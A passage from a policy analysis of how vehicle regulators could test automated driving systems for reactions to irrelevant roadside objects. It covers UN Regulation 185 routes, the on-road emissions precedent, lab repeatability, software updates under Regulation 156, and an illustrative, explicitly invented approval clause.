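| Fixed test in an annex | Amend UN Regulation 185 | A technical service | A finished car and specified objects | Manufacturers can train for it |
| Evidence in the safety case | Add it to UN guidance, which creates no new duty | The manufacturer | Its own network and simulator | The manufacturer chooses the cues |
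| Tests the authority chooses | None, if its power to run confirmatory tests is broad enough | The authority or a technical service | A finished car, plus a simulator for large numbers of trials | Authorities may differ in strictness |
| Checks after sale | None in the EU or the United States | The authority that monitors the market | A car from a dealer | The cars are already on the road |

A fixed test would give manufacturers the clearest target but would take the longest to introduce. The UN working group on automated driving systems has asked for authority to draft amendments to Regulation 185 and GTR 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it expects at least two rounds, with intermediate drafts for GRVA's session in January 2028 or sooner and final drafts no later than January 2029. The original regulation needs about a year to go from GRVA's approval in January 2026 to entry into force in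 January 2027. At the same pace, a test in the January 2028 drafts would take effect around January 2029, and one in the final drafts around January 2030. Governments usually also give manufacturers a transition period when they tighten a UN regulation.

Even a familiar kind of test can take years to become a requirement. In November 2026, the UN group responsible for automatic emergency braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. It plans for the new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with transition periods that run to 2030 or 2031. The group is also discussing light levels and the dummy's specification. This may be the nearest opportunity to put a misleading cue into an annex, because the group could require a second dummy in reflective clothing. Two of the three cars in the IIHS study failed to avoid a dummy dressed that way.

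China could move sooner because it belongs only to the 1998 treaty, whose members don't have to recognize each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that China's national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

The second route, evidence in the safety case, could begin in 2027. WP.29 may adopt the guidance document for Regulation 185 in March, and that document could include a paired test as an example of convincing evidence. A paired test could also be proposed to the UN group on artificial intelligence. The *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, lists risks and illustrative practices for managing them. An earlier version included "insufficient test coverage" among the risks, and a paired test would be a suitable way to manage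 that risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has also drafted a form for proposing changes, which has fields for the old wording, the new wording and a reason.

Since guidance cannot make the evidence compulsory, manufacturers and authorities may disagree about whether a safety case is complete without it. A new UN workshop might reduce such disputes. It first met in October 2026 to discuss how authorities should apply Regulation 185, and it can propose amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its joint secretaries are OICA, the carmakers' association, and the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection bodies. An authority could ask the workshop what evidence a manufacturer should supply about the features its network relies on.

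Under the third route, an authority could start as soon as Regulation 185 takes effect, if its power to run confirmatory tests covers paired tests. But manufacturers may apply to whichever authority tests least, since other countries normally have to accept the result. The wording of the power may also change, which matters to an authority that wants to choose its own tests. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them. It asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the section on assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

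Checks after sale suit the United States best, but they reach few cars elsewhere. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year. A country with 400,000 registrations would have to check only ten, and those checks also cover brakes, lights and emissions. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed linking monitoring more clearly to approval, so that findings from cars in service would lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The guidance may include a chapter on testing methods, which could describe a paired test but not require one.

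The routes would work best in sequence. Manufacturers would first learn from guidance that authorities expect the evidence. Tests chosen by authorities would then measure how strongly real cars react to irrelevant objects. Drafters could use those results to set a margin in an annex, which nobody can do convincingly now.

### The precedent of on-road emissions tests

Car regulators have already moved from a predictable test to one that varies. Until 2017, the EU measured a new car's exhaust emissions only in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed speed profile on rollers for about 20 minutes. In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize laboratory tests and to control nitrogen oxides fully only during them.

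Since September 2017, new types of car sold in the EU must also pass a test on public roads. A technician attaches a portable measuring device to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly a third of the distance each in town, on country roads and on motorways. The rules set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, but nobody knows the exact traffic or speeds in advance.

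This shows that type approval can work with conditions that vary within published limits. A catalogue of objects and places from which the authority draws at random would work the same way. The EU also introduced its limit gradually. At first, manufacturers had to run the road test for monitoring only. When the limit for nitrogen oxides took effect, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The EU later reduced this to about 114 milligrams, 1.43 times the laboratory limit.

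The comparison with emissions testing fails in three ways. The law already limited emissions, and a device can measure them on any drive, whereas a test for spurious features has no agreed limit and needs many pairs of runs. Emissions also depend largely on conditions that vary along a scale, such as speed and temperature, so a tester can cover the range. Roadside objects have no such scale, and a car that ignores mailboxes and litter bins may still brake for parcel lockers. Finally, Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a policy can learn a shortcut without anyone at the company knowing, so penalties for cheating would do less to prevent it than a duty to search for shortcuts.

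### Neutral rules and safe behavior

Some governments and manufacturers doubt that cars need special rules on artificial intelligence. Canada's expert told GRVA in 2023 that he still preferred technology-neutral requirements, according to the session report published with CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA's expert added that existing regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it.

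In late 2024, OICA recommended that a new UN group turn general AI laws into harmonized rules for cars without adding further requirements. The American representative called a full UN framework premature. Both statements appear in the session report published with *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a presentation by Britain's Department for Transport. In January 2026, Canada's representative was still encouraging experts not to consider regulation mature enough, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

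The call for neutrality is a weak argument against a paired test of behavior, because a car with hand-written software could fail it too. The concern about maturity is more serious. Without a well-founded margin, it is too early to put a number in an annex, but that doesn't rule out collecting results. Some governments also want to go further than Canada and the United States. In May 2026, Germany and Japan proposed that the UN group's document recommend defining test criteria and thresholds for artificial intelligence, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

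Approval should depend on whether a car drives safely, whatever the cause, as someone who prefers neutral rules could argue. If a car drives safely wherever its approval allows, an authority has no good reason to refuse it because of a measurement inside the network. But an authority sees only a small part of that driving. Suppose a shortcut is dangerous only when a mailbox stands on a fast road and another car follows closely, and this happens once every 100,000 kilometres. A test drive of 10,000 kilometres would have only about a 10% chance of including that situation, whereas in a paired test the authority creates it on purpose.

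The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, may have given supporters of the test their best argument. It wanted the UN document to address risks that conventional testing does not capture, and a harmful reaction to a rare combination of objects is one such risk. The council also asked that the document not pre-empt regulatory requirements, so it did not endorse a mandatory test.

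### Whether laboratories would agree

France's expert raised a concern in the 2023 discussion that machine learning is not repeatable, and Japan raised a similar one about end-to-end systems in 2026. Two technical services might test the same car and reach different verdicts because of differences in lighting or simulators, or by chance.

Chance alone can cause many disagreements between services. If a car has an 80% chance of passing, two services that work perfectly will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the test has enough trials to give a good car a 99% chance of passing, they will disagree only about 2% of the time. More trials do not correct a systematic difference between laboratories, such as two simulators that draw mailboxes differently. Several services would have to test the same car and compare results to find such differences before the test became compulsory.

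A random draw makes results harder to compare because two services would test different objects. The authority could record the draw so that a second service can repeat it. The services would also need common scenarios and interfaces. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2023) listed such infrastructure among the open tasks for making AI audits comparable.

### Access to the network and the skill to examine it

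Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep their networks secret, but a behavioral test needs only the finished car. For large numbers of trials, the manufacturer could connect its driving software to the authority's simulator without handing over the network's parameters. Only an audit of the network's internals requires access to those parameters, and the authority could have the manufacturer run it on its own computers while an examiner watches.

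Access to the network is more complicated when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier, because the carmaker may not have it either. In October 2026, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle, which could avoid repeating assessments for each vehicle type. They listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties, and suggested still validating the system in the vehicle. A paired test would need this in-vehicle validation, because the same network may react differently when the cameras are in other positions.

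Others have asked for more openness. In January 2023 the FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, spoke of the need for transparency at type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A few months earlier, France's expert had stressed the importance of being able to check that such systems work well, according to the session report with UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Neither specified how much access an authority should have.

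The best-documented of these objections is that technical services lack the skill, because authorities say so themselves. At WP.29 in 2024, the United Kingdom's representative named six UN regulations, such as those on braking and steering, that require a functional safety assessment. He said the UN had no framework for this when a system includes artificial intelligence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 to add two relevant risks to the UN group's catalogue: poorly defined competencies, and too little independence between those who develop a system and those who verify it.

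The lack of skill matters more for designing the test than for running it. Technical services already know how to repeat a drive past an obstacle and measure braking, but they have less experience in choosing irrelevant objects, checking whether a simulator reproduces them well enough and reviewing a manufacturer's statistics. A common catalogue and a fixed method of calculation would leave fewer of these decisions to each service.

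### What pilot audits have tried

Germany has made the most concrete attempt to build these skills. BSI and the parts supplier ZF worked for twelve months on a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep. B2B Cyber Security reports that they compiled 50 technical requirements for AI systems, developed a test environment and showed in simulation that the tests were feasible for selected uses. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep two use cases* (2022) describes preparations for testing the requirements in practice on two uses. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, is meant to produce test criteria.

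A BSI official said in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper" for this technology, because practical problems only appear in operation. BSI hoped that the project's guideline could become a basis for international standards. It submitted a guideline on AI security requirements in cars to GRVA in January 2025, and France submitted a paper on certifying transport systems that contain AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*.

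BSI has also worked with the association of TÜV inspection bodies on requirements for AI in transport. BSI gives the example of traffic sign recognition, which should still work in bad weather or when the camera or the sign is dirty or damaged. A test with dirty signs resembles the test in *Fail2Drive* that uses stop signs with stickers. It shows whether a system recognizes the signs it should, but not whether it also reacts to irrelevant objects such as a mailbox.

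The German pilot concerned the security of AI systems, so its success does not show that an auditor could find a spurious feature. Showing that an audit is feasible in a simulator also does not establish how many faults it would miss in a real car. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre contributed a 2025 paper to the UN discussion, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, but the paper is about uses of AI, not methods for auditing it.

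A more informative pilot would give several technical services two versions of the same driving software. The developers would train one version normally and plant a dependence on mailboxes in the other. The services would have to identify the faulty version without being told about the mailboxes. If five services all chose correctly, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because five guesses would all be right only about 3% of the time. The pilot should also include trials in which neither version has a planted fault, to measure false alarms.

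### Software updates and UN Regulation 156

A test result applies to one version of the software, and a manufacturer may release a new version every month. UN Regulation 156 already governs software updates. A manufacturer must first show an authority that it has a reliable system for managing updates, and receives a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If so, it must go to the approval authority, which can extend the approval, require more tests or ask for a new approval.

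Approved software can also carry an identification number for each UN regulation that applies to it. The manufacturer must change the number whenever a software change requires an extension or a new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval. In May 2026, CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection organizations, proposed that the UN group's document cover these version checks and standardized access to diagnostic information.

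Regulation 156 provides a procedure for deciding when to test again, but it contains no driving test. The manufacturer also makes the first decision about whether a change calls for retesting. A company might treat a retrained network as a minor improvement because it had fewer collisions in simulation, even though the network had learned to brake for mailboxes. A requirement on spurious features should therefore state which changes always require a new test.

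In 2022, the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needed approval under Regulation 156 before the manufacturer put it into cars. In 2023, France's expert welcomed the principle that manufacturers should validate software and then freeze it. Freezing the network makes the test easier, because cars on the road have the same network as the car that passed.

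In an October 2026 presentation, the Netherlands proposed instead that an authority certify how a manufacturer manages artificial intelligence, including its data, training and model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and re-approving model updates. It would save work but, like an audit of safety management, could miss a shortcut in a particular update. A reasonable compromise would be to let manufacturers with good procedures run the repeat tests themselves, while the authority chooses the objects and checks a sample.

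Frequent testing also makes a car more likely to fail by chance. If a car that ignores all the objects has an 80% chance of passing each test, it would pass after all 12 monthly updates only about 7% of the time. A test repeated after every update therefore needs more trials than a one-time test, which is practical only in simulation. The UN working group has listed system updates and thresholds as subjects for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

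### An illustrative requirement

The following wording is an invented example and does not come from any regulation or proposal. It covers only roadside objects, because competent people can agree that a car should ignore many of them.

An approval rule could require that an object beside the road not change the vehicle's average acceleration by 0.2 m/s² or more if the object cannot enter the vehicle's path, no traffic rule refers to it and a competent and careful driver would ignore it. After receiving the final software, the authority would draw 20 such objects at random from a published catalogue and test each at 80 places, with and without the object, in a simulator it has accepted for this purpose. It would use each place for only one object and repeat a sample of the tests with real objects. To pass, the vehicle would need a 90% confidence interval for the change in acceleration that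 lies between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s² for every object, and a change of more than 1 m/s² in either direction in no more than 9 of the 1,600 pairs of runs. At the same places, it would also have to avoid a pedestrian who steps into its path in randomly chosen clothing, wherever a competent and careful driver could do so. The authority would require a new test before the manufacturer released any software that could change how the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates.

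The clause is neutral about technology because it does not mention neural networks, and under it a car is assessed only on how it moves. A car that could otherwise pass the test by ignoring everything would fail under the fourth paragraph. Staying within the limit of nine large changes would give 95% confidence that such changes occur in fewer than 1% of cases, provided the test locations represent the places where the car will drive.

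The clause only partly answers the objection about repeatability. If the spread between places is 0.30 m/s², as assumed in the earlier example, a car that ignores all 20 objects would pass after 12 updates more than 99% of the time. Two services would therefore probably agree about such a car if their simulators give matching results, but they would still disagree about cars close to the limit.

The authority needs the finished car and a way to connect its software to the simulator, but not the network's parameters. The technical service needs little new skill to follow the procedure. Most of the difficult work is compiling the catalogue and accepting the simulator, which a few experts could do for all authorities.

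Repeating the test after each update also seems manageable. The test has 3,200 runs for the objects and 1,600 for the pedestrian, or 40 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds per run. The tests with real objects would take more effort per run, but RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own before it approved Tesla's system.

The clause does not cover a car that stays stopped at a green light or drives into a blocked lane because the cones are missing, and those failures would need separate clauses. The clause's weakest part is the limit of 0.2 m/s², because no accident data support that number. A government could first require the test for monitoring only, before anyone can fail it, as the EU did with on-road emissions. The authority would publish how strongly each car reacted to the objects and compare the results with those of competent drivers at the same places. It could then use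 the comparison to set the limit.
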